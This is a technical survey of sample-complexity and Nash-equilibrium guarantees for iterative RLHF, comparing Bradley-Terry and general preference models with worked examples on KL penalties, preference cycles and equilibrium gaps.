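# Sample complexity and Nash-equilibrium guarantees for iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback

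## Iterative preference training and what a sample-complexity bound says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, so engineers do not have to specify a numerical reward in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. For language models, an annotator usually compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers start with a model that can already write fluent text and use these comparisons to train it towards responses that people prefer.

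Good comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) centres its account of RLHF on this difficulty. Theorists therefore ask how many comparisons are enough to guarantee that the trained model is close to the best one available. "Best" needs a careful definition because preferences can run in a circle, with response A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

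### One round of the loop

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. A language model is a policy, since it can give different answers to the same question. In each round of iterative RLHF, the developer draws a batch of prompts, samples two responses to each, obtains a comparison for each pair, and updates the policy on the comparisons gathered so far. The updated policy then generates responses for the next round.

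*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this process as T rounds with m comparisons in each. The two responses to a prompt can come from different policies, one being the learner's current best guess and the other a policy the learner picks because its responses are informative.

Methods differ in how they perform the update. In the pipeline of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the developer first trains a reward model, which scores single responses, and then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly. Other methods fit a model of the comparisons themselves or train the policy directly on the comparisons. The labels do not always come from people. The same paper used a much larger reward model in place of human annotators, and such substitutes are common in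 research.

The alternative is to collect one dataset at the start and never add to it. This is simpler, but the comparisons are then between responses from the old model, and the new model may write quite different ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two main challenges of preference data, the need for comparisons on the current model's own output and the cost and complexity of collecting the data.

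### The reference policy and the KL penalty

The training objective usually combines the win rate with a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, which is the model before preference training. The penalty is a coefficient β times a measure of distance between the two policies, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so a small β means weak regularization. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy.

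Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Annotators prefer A in 80% of comparisons. A policy that gives A 90% of the time then wins 62% of its comparisons against the reference policy, if a pair of identical responses counts as a coin flip. Its divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, which leaves a score of 0.583, better than the 0.5 that the reference policy scores against itself. With β = 1 the score drops to about 0.25, which is worse than staying at the reference policy. The best policy against this opponent gives A about 95% of the time at β = 0.1 and 57% at β = 1.

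The penalty bites much harder on responses that the reference policy seldom produces. Let it give A just 1% of the time. Raising A to 99% would lift the win rate to about 79%, but the divergence is now 4.5, and even at β = 0.1 the penalty of 0.45 more than wipes out the gain. The best compromise brings A up to about 17%. (In these examples the opponent stays put. In the preference game the rival adapts as well, and the same penalty applies to it.)

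Ye and colleagues give several reasons for accepting this drawback. A learned preference model is accurate mainly near the responses it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them can score well with poor responses. Annotators make mistakes and may not be representative. The penalty also keeps the policy random, as language models ordinarily are, whereas maximising the win rate alone against a fixed opponent would typically lead to a single response per prompt.

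### How to read a guarantee

A typical theorem has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε after n comparisons. The smallest case has one pair of responses and an unknown probability that A beats B. The learner buys n comparisons and records the share that A wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, gives an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ once

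n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 738 comparisons. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises the number to 18,445, twenty-five times as many. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 with ε back at 0.05 only about doubles it, to 1,521. In nearly every bound in the field, increasing accuracy takes many more additional samples than increasing confidence.

The probability refers to chance in how the data are collected. If the whole procedure ran a thousand times with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about fifty runs to miss the target. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that the theorem guarantees nothing for those runs, and a developer who trains once can't tell from the theorem whether the run was one of them. The number n is large enough for the least favourable preferences that the assumptions allow,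 so a particular problem may need far fewer comparisons.

When the output is a policy, ε is the *equilibrium gap*, roughly the largest margin by which any rival policy could beat it after penalties. Many theorems give only the order of n, such as O(1/ε²), which describes how n grows as ε shrinks but omits a constant that may be large.

### Regret, and what it implies about samples

Much of the literature states its results as bounds on *regret*, the sum of the equilibrium gaps of the policies used over all rounds. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) both use this definition, with one comparison per round.

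Dividing a regret bound by the number of rounds, T, bounds the average gap per round, and solving for T gives a sample bound. If regret is at most C√T, the average gap is at most C/√T, which falls to ε once T reaches C²/ε². If regret is at most C ln T, the average gap is at most C ln T / T, which falls to ε after about C/ε rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. The table gives the number of rounds until the average gap reaches ε.

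| Target ε | Regret √T | Regret ln T | Regret 10 ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 36 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 650 | 9,100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 9,100 | 117,000 |

The last column shows why constants matter. A logarithmic bound with a constant ten times larger is worse than the √T bound at ε = 0.1 and hardly better at ε = 0.01. The logarithmic bound is clearly better only at high accuracy, so comparing two algorithms by their rates alone can favor the wrong one at the accuracy people want.

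If the average gap is small, at least one of the T policies must have a gap at least that small, but the average doesn't identify which one. The learner can keep all T policies and answer each prompt with one drawn at random. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that the gap of this mixture is at most the regret divided by T. They define regret against the single best rival in hindsight, so it is never larger than the sum of gaps. But storing every past version of a large language model is unattractive. Ye and colleagues instead pick the best policy with a validation set, which takes additional data.

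### Rounds, comparisons and computation

When each round uses one comparison, T counts both rounds and comparisons, but the two counts differ when each round uses a batch. Ye and colleagues argue that updating a language model after every comparison is not feasible. In their main online theorem, the number of rounds depends mostly on how complicated the unknown preferences may be, while the batch size grows as 1/ε². Ten times the accuracy therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many comparisons per round, but few if any extra rounds.

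In the theoretical algorithm of Nan and colleagues, the number of comparisons can far exceed the number of rounds. The regret bound is stated in rounds, but the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³. With the batch schedule in their theorem, 100 rounds use up to about 26 million comparisons. Their experiment ran a simplified version of the algorithm for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each.

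Sample-complexity bounds do not count computation. Many theorems assume a *minimax oracle*, a subroutine that returns the exact equilibrium of any preference model it is given, and they treat each call as a single step, however long it would really take. An algorithm can therefore need few comparisons and still be impossible to run. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) presents three algorithms and is explicit about this problem with the first, which has low regret but needs time and memory proportional to the number of candidate policies. That rules it out for any rich set of policies. The other two need time and memory that grow only with the logarithm of that number, provided a subroutine for solving classification problems is available.

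### The function class

No learner can compare every pair of responses to every prompt, so it has to generalize from the pairs it has seen. In the theory, it does this using a *function class*, a set of candidate preference functions fixed before any data arrive. For every prompt and pair of responses, each candidate gives a probability that the first response beats the second. The learner tries to find which candidates fit the comparisons it has seen.

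Most bounds depend on the logarithm of the size of the class. In the Hoeffding example, to get N estimates right at once from one shared sample, we replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2N/δ). With ε = δ = 0.05, a million estimates then need 3,501 comparisons, where a single one needed 738. But neural networks make very large classes. A network with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 128 billion settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 89 billion. A bound proportional to it would be useless in practice. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both remark that their results extend to infinite classes if the size of the class is replaced by its covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate all the others closely. The covering number may be much smaller for a real network, but their theorems don't estimate it.

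The other standard assumption is *realizability*, which means that the true preference function belongs to the class. The Bradley-Terry model derives every preference from a score for each response, so it cannot represent a cycle. If the true preferences are cyclic and the class contains only Bradley-Terry functions, more comparisons will make the estimate more precise, but it will not converge to the true preference function. A larger class makes realizability more believable but worsens the bound. Nan and colleagues instead make the assumption about policies, requiring that their set of candidate policies contain the equilibrium and, away from it, the result of each ideal update.

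### Learning preferences and solving a known game

When the preferences are known, finding the equilibrium is an optimization problem that requires no comparisons, but it becomes a statistical problem when the preferences must be learned from comparisons.

If three responses beat one another in a circle, each winning 60% of the time against the next, then the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives each response a third of the time. A learner who doesn't know the win rates can estimate them. By the calculation above, 958 comparisons per pair, or 2,874 in total, put all three estimates within 0.05 of the true rates with probability 95%. The learner then solves the estimated game as if it were the true one. Since no estimate is off by more than 0.05, no rival can beat the resulting policy more than 55% of the time. Estimating the win rates is a statistical problem, while solving the estimated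 game is an optimization problem. Theorems about optimization also use the phrase "after T iterations", but those iterations are steps of calculation that involve no annotators.

Yue and colleagues introduced *dueling bandits* in 2009, before language models of this kind existed. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks two of K options and observes only which one wins. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reports their result that the best achievable regret is of order (K/Δ) log n after n duels, where Δ is the smallest margin by which one option beats another. Yue and colleagues assumed that the options form a consistent ranking. Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption, let the best choice depend on context, and proposed aiming for a randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy.

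Nash learning from human feedback brought the idea to language models in 2023. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed training a preference model on comparisons and then computing its equilibrium. Their convergence theory treats the preference model as given. Finite-sample analysis followed from 2024, when Ye and colleagues bounded the number of comparisons needed with a KL penalty and unknown general preferences. They describe their work as complementary to that of Munos and colleagues. In 2026, Nan and colleagues found that most analyses still treated the preference game as known.

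## Bradley-Terry and general models of preference

For a fixed prompt, the Bradley-Terry model gives every response a a single number, its reward r(a). The chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward advantage of 1 gives about 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards.

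Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins more than half the time exactly when it has the higher reward. So if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), and A must usually beat C. This property, called transitivity, holds for any choice of rewards. The model also fixes how often A must beat C, because the logarithm of the odds of winning equals the difference in rewards, and these differences add. If A beats B 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and B beats C 80% of the time (4 to 1), then the odds of A beating C must be 36 to 1, or about 97%.

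A *general preference model* does without rewards. It is any function that gives a probability for each ordered pair of responses, subject to one condition:

P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1.

For K responses to one prompt, the Bradley-Terry model has K − 1 free parameters, while the general model has K(K − 1)/2, one per pair. With 100 responses, that is 99 parameters versus 4,950. The extra parameters let the general model represent a preference for response C over response A regardless of how either compares with a third response, B.

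### A cycle worked through

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.8, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The table gives each row's win rate against each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average over the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these preferences still produces a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited comparisons and a separate reward fitted for each response, the model ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses they are compared with, which voting theorists call the Borda score. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average true win rate, since otherwise a small change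 in its reward would improve the fit. The average predicted win rate rises with the reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by average true win rate.

If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted order is therefore A, B, C, with rewards of about 0.69, 0.14 and 0. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 67% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. It also predicts that A beats B 63% of the time and that B beats C 53% of the time, while the true rates are 90% and 80%.

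A policy that maximises this reward without a KL penalty always answers A, and a rival that always answers C beats it 60% of the time. The equilibrium without a penalty, also known as the *von Neumann winner*, is a mixture that gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. To find it, take the margins above one half, which are 0.4 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. Against the mixture, A breaks even when 0.4b = 0.1c, B when 0.3c = 0.4a, and C when 0.1a = 0.3b. So c = 4b and a = 3b, and the probabilities are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Each response then scores exactly one half against the mixture:

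- A: 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5
- B: 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5
- C: 0.375 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Any rival policy is also a mixture of the three responses, so it too scores one half. The largest weight falls on C, which the Bradley-Terry fit ranks last. Only C beats A, and it does so narrowly, so the mixture needs a lot of C.

The mixture is not the better policy for every purpose. Against an opponent that picks one of the three responses at random, always answering A wins 60% of the time, while the mixture wins exactly half. The mixture protects against the worst rival but can do worse against ordinary ones. The Borda order also has a known drawback. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours broadly acceptable responses, which critics have long taken to mean bland ones.

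Iterative training adds a further difficulty, because the theorem averages win rates over the distribution that generates the candidates, and that distribution changes with the policy. Suppose the policy now gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and both responses in each new comparison are drawn from it. The average win rates become 0.53 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.55 for C, so a reward fitted to the new batch ranks C first. If the policy then gives C 80% of the time, B ranks first with 0.70, and a policy that mostly gives B puts A first again. A developer who refits the reward to each new batch could cycle indefinitely, though keeping the older comparisons in the dataset would dampen this effect. If the candidates come from the equilibrium mixture, all three averages are one half and the fitted rewards are equal.

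### The generalized bilinear model

Between the scalar reward and the completely general model lies the generalized bilinear preference model, which Lee and colleagues use for their analysis. It describes each response a by a list of d numbers, its features φ(a), and sets

P(a beats b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)).

Here μ is a known increasing function with μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, such as the logistic function. Θ is an unknown d × d matrix of weights. It is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that Θᵢⱼ = −Θⱼᵢ. Swapping a and b therefore flips the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to one.

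Two features are enough for a cycle. If the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 1 and −1, the score is

φ₁(a)φ₂(b) − φ₂(a)φ₁(b).

Each response can be represented as an arrow from the origin in the plane. Response a usually beats b when the anticlockwise turn from a's arrow to b's is less than half a circle. For example, if the arrows for A, B and C end at (1, 0), (0, 2.20) and (−0.63, −0.41), the scores are 2.20 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. The logistic function converts these scores into preference probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The preferences can form a cycle because the arrows go all the way round the circle.

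Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that Bradley-Terry is a special case of this model. If the first feature is the reward and the second is a constant c, the score is c times the difference in rewards, as in Bradley-Terry. In the picture, all the arrows then end on one horizontal line, so they span less than half a turn and the preferences cannot form a cycle. Zhang and colleagues also prove that 2K features are enough to reproduce any table of scores among K responses, even if the preferences are cyclic.

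The bilinear form also needs less computation than the usual kind of preference model, in which a language model takes both responses as input and predicts the winner. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs of the usual model. A bilinear model processes each response once to compute its features, then gets all the scores by simple arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues add that models that take both responses together are sensitive to which one comes first in the prompt, even after training on shuffled pairs. This sensitivity can violate the condition, assumed by nearly every theorem, that the probability of A beating B and the probability of B beating A sum to one.

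### Free parameters and sample counts

A reward that is linear in d features has d free parameters, while an unrestricted d × d skew-symmetric matrix has d(d − 1)/2, since the entries below the diagonal determine the rest. Lee and colleagues allow the matrix to have a low *rank*, meaning it combines only a few two-dimensional pictures like the one above. A matrix built from r of them has rank 2r and r(2d − 2r − 1) free parameters.

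| Model | Free parameters | d = 100 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | d | 100 | 4,096 |
| Skew-symmetric, rank 2 | 2d − 3 | 197 | 8,189 |
| Skew-symmetric, rank 6 | 6d − 21 | 579 | 24,555 |
| Skew-symmetric, unrestricted | d(d − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 8,386,560 |

Each 16-bit parameter in these counts adds about 11 to the logarithm of the size of the function class. At d = 4,096, a sample bound proportional to that logarithm therefore grows about two thousandfold when an unrestricted matrix replaces a linear reward. The bound only about doubles if the matrix has rank 2, so by this measure, allowing cycles requires far fewer additional samples when they have a simple structure.

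The comparison treats the features as known in advance, as Lee and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues instead take them from the last hidden layer of a language model. If the developer also trains that model on the preference comparisons, the reward model and the bilinear model both have billions of free parameters, and the difference between the rows of the table hardly matters.

### Where cycles come from

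Economists and psychologists studied cyclic choice long before it became a concern in training language models. The usual references are Kenneth May's *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954) and Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Lee and colleagues cite both when they argue that scalar rewards are too narrow. The two papers are indirect evidence about RLHF, since neither concerns the comparison of machine-written text. They remain useful for the mechanisms that later work takes from them.

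Comparing responses on several criteria at once, an idea associated with Tversky, can produce cyclic preferences even when the judge follows a definite rule. Suppose accuracy ranks three responses A, B, C, clarity ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B. A judge who picks whichever response is better on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

The same arithmetic produces a cycle in a group of three annotators who each hold one of those rankings. Each annotator is consistent, yet two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and credits May with extending it to preferences that vary at random. Pooling across annotators is the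 more relevant mechanism for RLHF, because a preference dataset combines the judgments of many people.

If three annotators rank three responses and every ranking is equally likely, pooling their rankings gives a majority cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. With more responses, there are more triples in which a cycle can occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) bounds the probability of a cycle for any number of annotators and responses. It also analyses a model with unequal probabilities, because it considers equally likely rankings often too restrictive an assumption. Real annotators agree on a good deal, which makes cycles rarer.

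Pooling can also create cycles only up to a certain strength. A consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so across a population of such people the three probabilities sum to at most 2. If the three are equal, each can be at most two thirds. Bradley-Terry noise in each person's answers doesn't change this, because the noisy probabilities are themselves averages over random rankings. In the worked example the sum is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, which disagreement between consistent people can't produce. If everyone's answers were fixed, at least 30% of the annotators would have to hold cyclic preferences themselves. The milder cycle, in which each of the three preferences has probability 0.6, sums to 1.8, so pooling alone could produce it.

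### Measurements on model judges

Recent measurements mostly concern language models that judge responses in place of people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21% to 23%. Random choices would produce a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes), so the weaker judge was not far from guessing. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the answers apart and fell back on its biases.

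In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found a similar spread on long-form answers, with violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Their dataset contains 1.3 million human comparisons, but these rates are only for the model judges.

A count of cycles is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry by itself. Three equally good responses satisfy the model, yet with one comparison per pair they produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Distinguishing systematic cycles from chance ones requires repeating each comparison to estimate the probability that each response wins. Chawla and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models and four tasks, two involving judgment (which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit) and two factual (which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life). Each task had 50 items, and the models compared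 every pair under four wordings and in both orders.

They tested a consequence of Bradley-Terry called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. They measured the average shortfall from this rule and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets, where a single ranking plus noise generated the answers. The observed shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and it remained when they held the wording and the order fixed. So these judges do depart from Bradley-Terry, at least if the simulation is a good approximation, since it uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores.

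Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 70%, the model fails even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle, in which one language model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But they also found violations in comparisons of city populations, where a correct order exists. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to switch between ranking Denver among the three largest cities and ranking it 41st of the 50. A general preference model trained on such a judge would reproduce these errors, and its equilibrium would be based on them.

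Chawla and colleagues instead propose a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own ranking. On held-out pairs, the mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases. When they fitted it to human answers to the car dilemmas, a ranking that protects children and pregnant women received 59% of the weight, and one that protects doctors and executives received 26%. This is good evidence that people disagree systematically, but it doesn't measure how often human preferences form cycles. That rate is hard to find for language-model responses, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

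Several findings weaken the case for a general preference model. When Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions and switched answer positions, the cycles they had seen on single instructions disappeared, leaving none among 20 models. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports more intransitivity when a judge compares two responses directly than when it scores each one separately, so part of the intransitivity comes from how the judge is asked. *ELSPR* (2025), on cleaning the training data of model judges, associates cycles with responses that are nearly indistinguishable or that each excel on a different criterion. Cycles among nearly indistinguishable responses do little harm, because the win rates are all near one half and every policy is close to equilibrium. A general model can help when the responses excel on different criteria.

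### Does higher accuracy show intransitivity?

In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same starting model on the same comparisons. They tested both on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the response already marked as better. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Starting model | Type | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
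|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley-Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2B | General | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | General | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The general model scores about seven points higher on reasoning with either starting model, and the two types score nearly the same on other tasks. Ye and colleagues tuned the training settings mainly for the Bradley-Terry reward model, so the comparison if anything favoured that model. Their training data contained little mathematics or code, and they interpret the gain as better generalization to unfamiliar tasks.

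A likely explanation for the general model's seven-point lead in reasoning is that it reads both solutions together and can compare them step by step, whereas the reward model has to judge each one alone. The lead is not evidence of cycles. When a prompt comes with one marked pair, a scalar reward can get that pair right by giving the better response the higher number. A perfect Bradley-Terry model would therefore score 100% on a benchmark made of such pairs, so its inability to represent cycles can't explain the gap. Cycles are also least expected in reasoning, because an answer to a mathematics problem is usually right or wrong.

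Ye and colleagues also mention that Bradley-Terry models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice, and take this as a possible sign that human preferences are too complicated for these models. Noise explains the low accuracy just as well, because if annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, no model can predict more than 70% of their answers.

A fairer test of intransitivity needs data in which the same responses appear in several pairs. Zhang and colleagues built such a dataset with cyclic preferences, and their bilinear model predicted it almost perfectly while Bradley-Terry models did no better than chance. This confirms that the bilinear model can learn cycles when they are present. Its gains over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench don't establish how common cycles are in ordinary preference data, for the reason given above.

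A more flexible preference model does not always produce a better policy. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with two existing iterative methods, using either a Bradley-Terry or a bilinear preference model. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the resulting models' answers with reference answers. In all four pairings of method and preference-model size, the bilinear version had a higher raw win rate but a lower length-corrected one, and its answers were longer. With one method and the larger preference model, the raw win rate rose from 38.6% to 41.5% while the corrected rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%, and the average answer grew from 1,969 to 3,249 characters or tokens (the paper does not state the unit). Their own training method, which also used the bilinear model, did much better, with a corrected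 rate of 56.5% against 41.9% for a standard online method with a Bradley-Terry reward. But it also rescales each dimension of preference separately and adjusts the weights when one begins to dominate, so the gain can't be credited to the preference model alone.

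## What it means for a policy to be near equilibrium

The target of training is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy. Both policies respond to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one of the two responses. P(π beats π′) is the probability that the first player's policy π wins against the second player's policy π′, averaged over prompts, responses and annotators. One player always wins, so the two win rates add up to one.

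A von Neumann winner is a policy π* that satisfies

P(π* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 for every rival policy π′.

For a single prompt, it is enough to check rivals that always give the same response, because a randomised rival's win rate is an average of theirs. Dudík and colleagues named the concept in 2015, but voting theorists already knew it as a *maximal lottery*. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras in the 1960s and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn in 1984.

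### Why a von Neumann winner exists

Suppose one player has to announce a policy before the other chooses. In the earlier A, B, C cycle, the best single response to announce is A, which still loses to C 60% of the time. Announcing first is therefore a disadvantage when neither player can randomise.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that randomising removes the disadvantage:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′) = min over π′ of max over π of P(π beats π′).

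Call this common value v. The first player can guarantee a win rate of v, and the second player can hold the first to v, which guarantees the second player 1 − v. Both players have the same policies and rules, so they can guarantee the same win rate. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is one half. Any policy that attains the maximum on the left therefore wins at least half the time against every rival, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner.

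The guarantee covers only rivals in the set of policies being considered. Dudík and colleagues let that set be, for example, all decision trees, and their winner, a random draw from the set, beats or ties every policy in it. A policy at equilibrium among all the policies an 8-billion-parameter network can represent may still lose to a larger network.

### The penalised game

When both players pay the KL penalty, the first player's score is

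J(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π, ref) + β·KL(π′, ref).

The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the first player's score, so the two scores still sum to one. The argument above therefore applies, and the value is still one half.

Without a KL penalty there can be many equilibria. For instance, every policy is one if annotators are indifferent between all responses. Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium when the penalty is included. The win rate is linear in π and the KL divergence is strictly convex, so J has a single peak in π, and there is only one best reply to each opposing policy. If two policies were both equilibria, each would be a best reply to the other as well as to itself, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Since there is only one best reply, the two policies must be the same.

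The best reply also has an explicit form. Against an opponent π′, the first player chooses the probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) · [P(a beats π′) − β·ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))].

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so P(a beats π′) − β·ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) must be the same for every response a. Solving for π(a) shows that it is proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(P(a beats π′)/β). At equilibrium the policy is its own best reply, which gives

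π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats π*)/β).

The policy appears on both sides of this condition, so it must be solved for and can't be computed directly. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995.

The table lists solutions to the condition for the A, B, C cycle when the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time. The last column shows how often the strongest rival beats the equilibrium policy, without counting the penalty.

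| β | A | B | C | Strongest rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 31.7% | 31.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 47.8% | 15.9% | 36.3% | 52.7% |
| 0.01 | 39.2% | 12.2% | 48.5% | 50.3% |
| no penalty | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At β = 1 the policy barely differs from the reference, and a rival that always answers A beats it almost 60% of the time. The policy is still the exact equilibrium of the penalised game, because the rival's penalty would be larger than its advantage.

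### The equilibrium gap

A learner with finite data will miss the equilibrium, and the *equilibrium gap* measures by how much:

gap(π) = 1/2 − min over π′ of J(π, π′).

The equilibrium gap is zero at the regularized equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Some papers instead bound the *duality gap*, which is the best score any policy can get against π minus the worst score π can get. Since J(π′, π) = 1 − J(π, π′), the best score against π is one minus π's worst score, so the duality gap is 1 − 2·min J(π, π′), or twice the equilibrium gap. Ye and colleagues use this to convert their guarantee from one measure to the other.

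Dudík and colleagues score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, which introduces the same factor of two, so their ε-approximate winner wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time. If the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², confusing the two conventions when comparing theorems changes the sample count by a factor of four.

The gap is also an average over prompts, and the strongest rival can choose its reply to each prompt separately. Without a penalty, the gap on one prompt can be as large as 0.5. A policy with an average gap of 0.01 could therefore be at equilibrium on 98% of prompts and lose every comparison to that rival on the other 2%.

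### Last, average and best policy

A training run produces a sequence of policies, and theorems differ in whether they cover the last policy, the best one or a mixture of them all. In the A, B, C cycle without a penalty, suppose the policy always answers A in three of eight rounds, B in one and C in four. The gaps of these policies are 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.3 for C. The best policy has a gap of 0.1, while the last has a gap of 0.4 if it answers B. A mixture that picks one of the eight at random gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, which is the von Neumann winner.

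Many theorems cover only the average policy because, as Munos and colleagues note, the policies of standard regret-minimising algorithms can keep circling the equilibrium while their average converges to it. A developer who wants to deploy a single network needs a guarantee for the last policy, which only some algorithms have. Averaging the networks' weights takes less memory than storing every network, and Munos and colleagues try a version of this, but the resulting network only approximates the average policy.

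A guarantee for the best policy of the run leaves the developer to find it, and this is expensive because the gap depends on the strongest rival. The formula for the best reply turns the gap into

gap(π) = β·ln(Σ π_ref(a)·exp(P(a beats π)/β)) + β·KL(π, ref) − 1/2.

With small β, rare responses with high win rates dominate the sum. Suppose training has left the policy identical to the reference policy, and one in a thousand of its responses is of a kind that always beats the others. Its win rate against the reference policy is exactly one half, which seems consistent with equilibrium, but its gap is 0.013 at β = 0.1, 0.16 at β = 0.05 and 0.43 at β = 0.01. An evaluator who draws a thousand responses from the reference policy to look for strong rivals has a 37% chance of seeing none of the winning kind.

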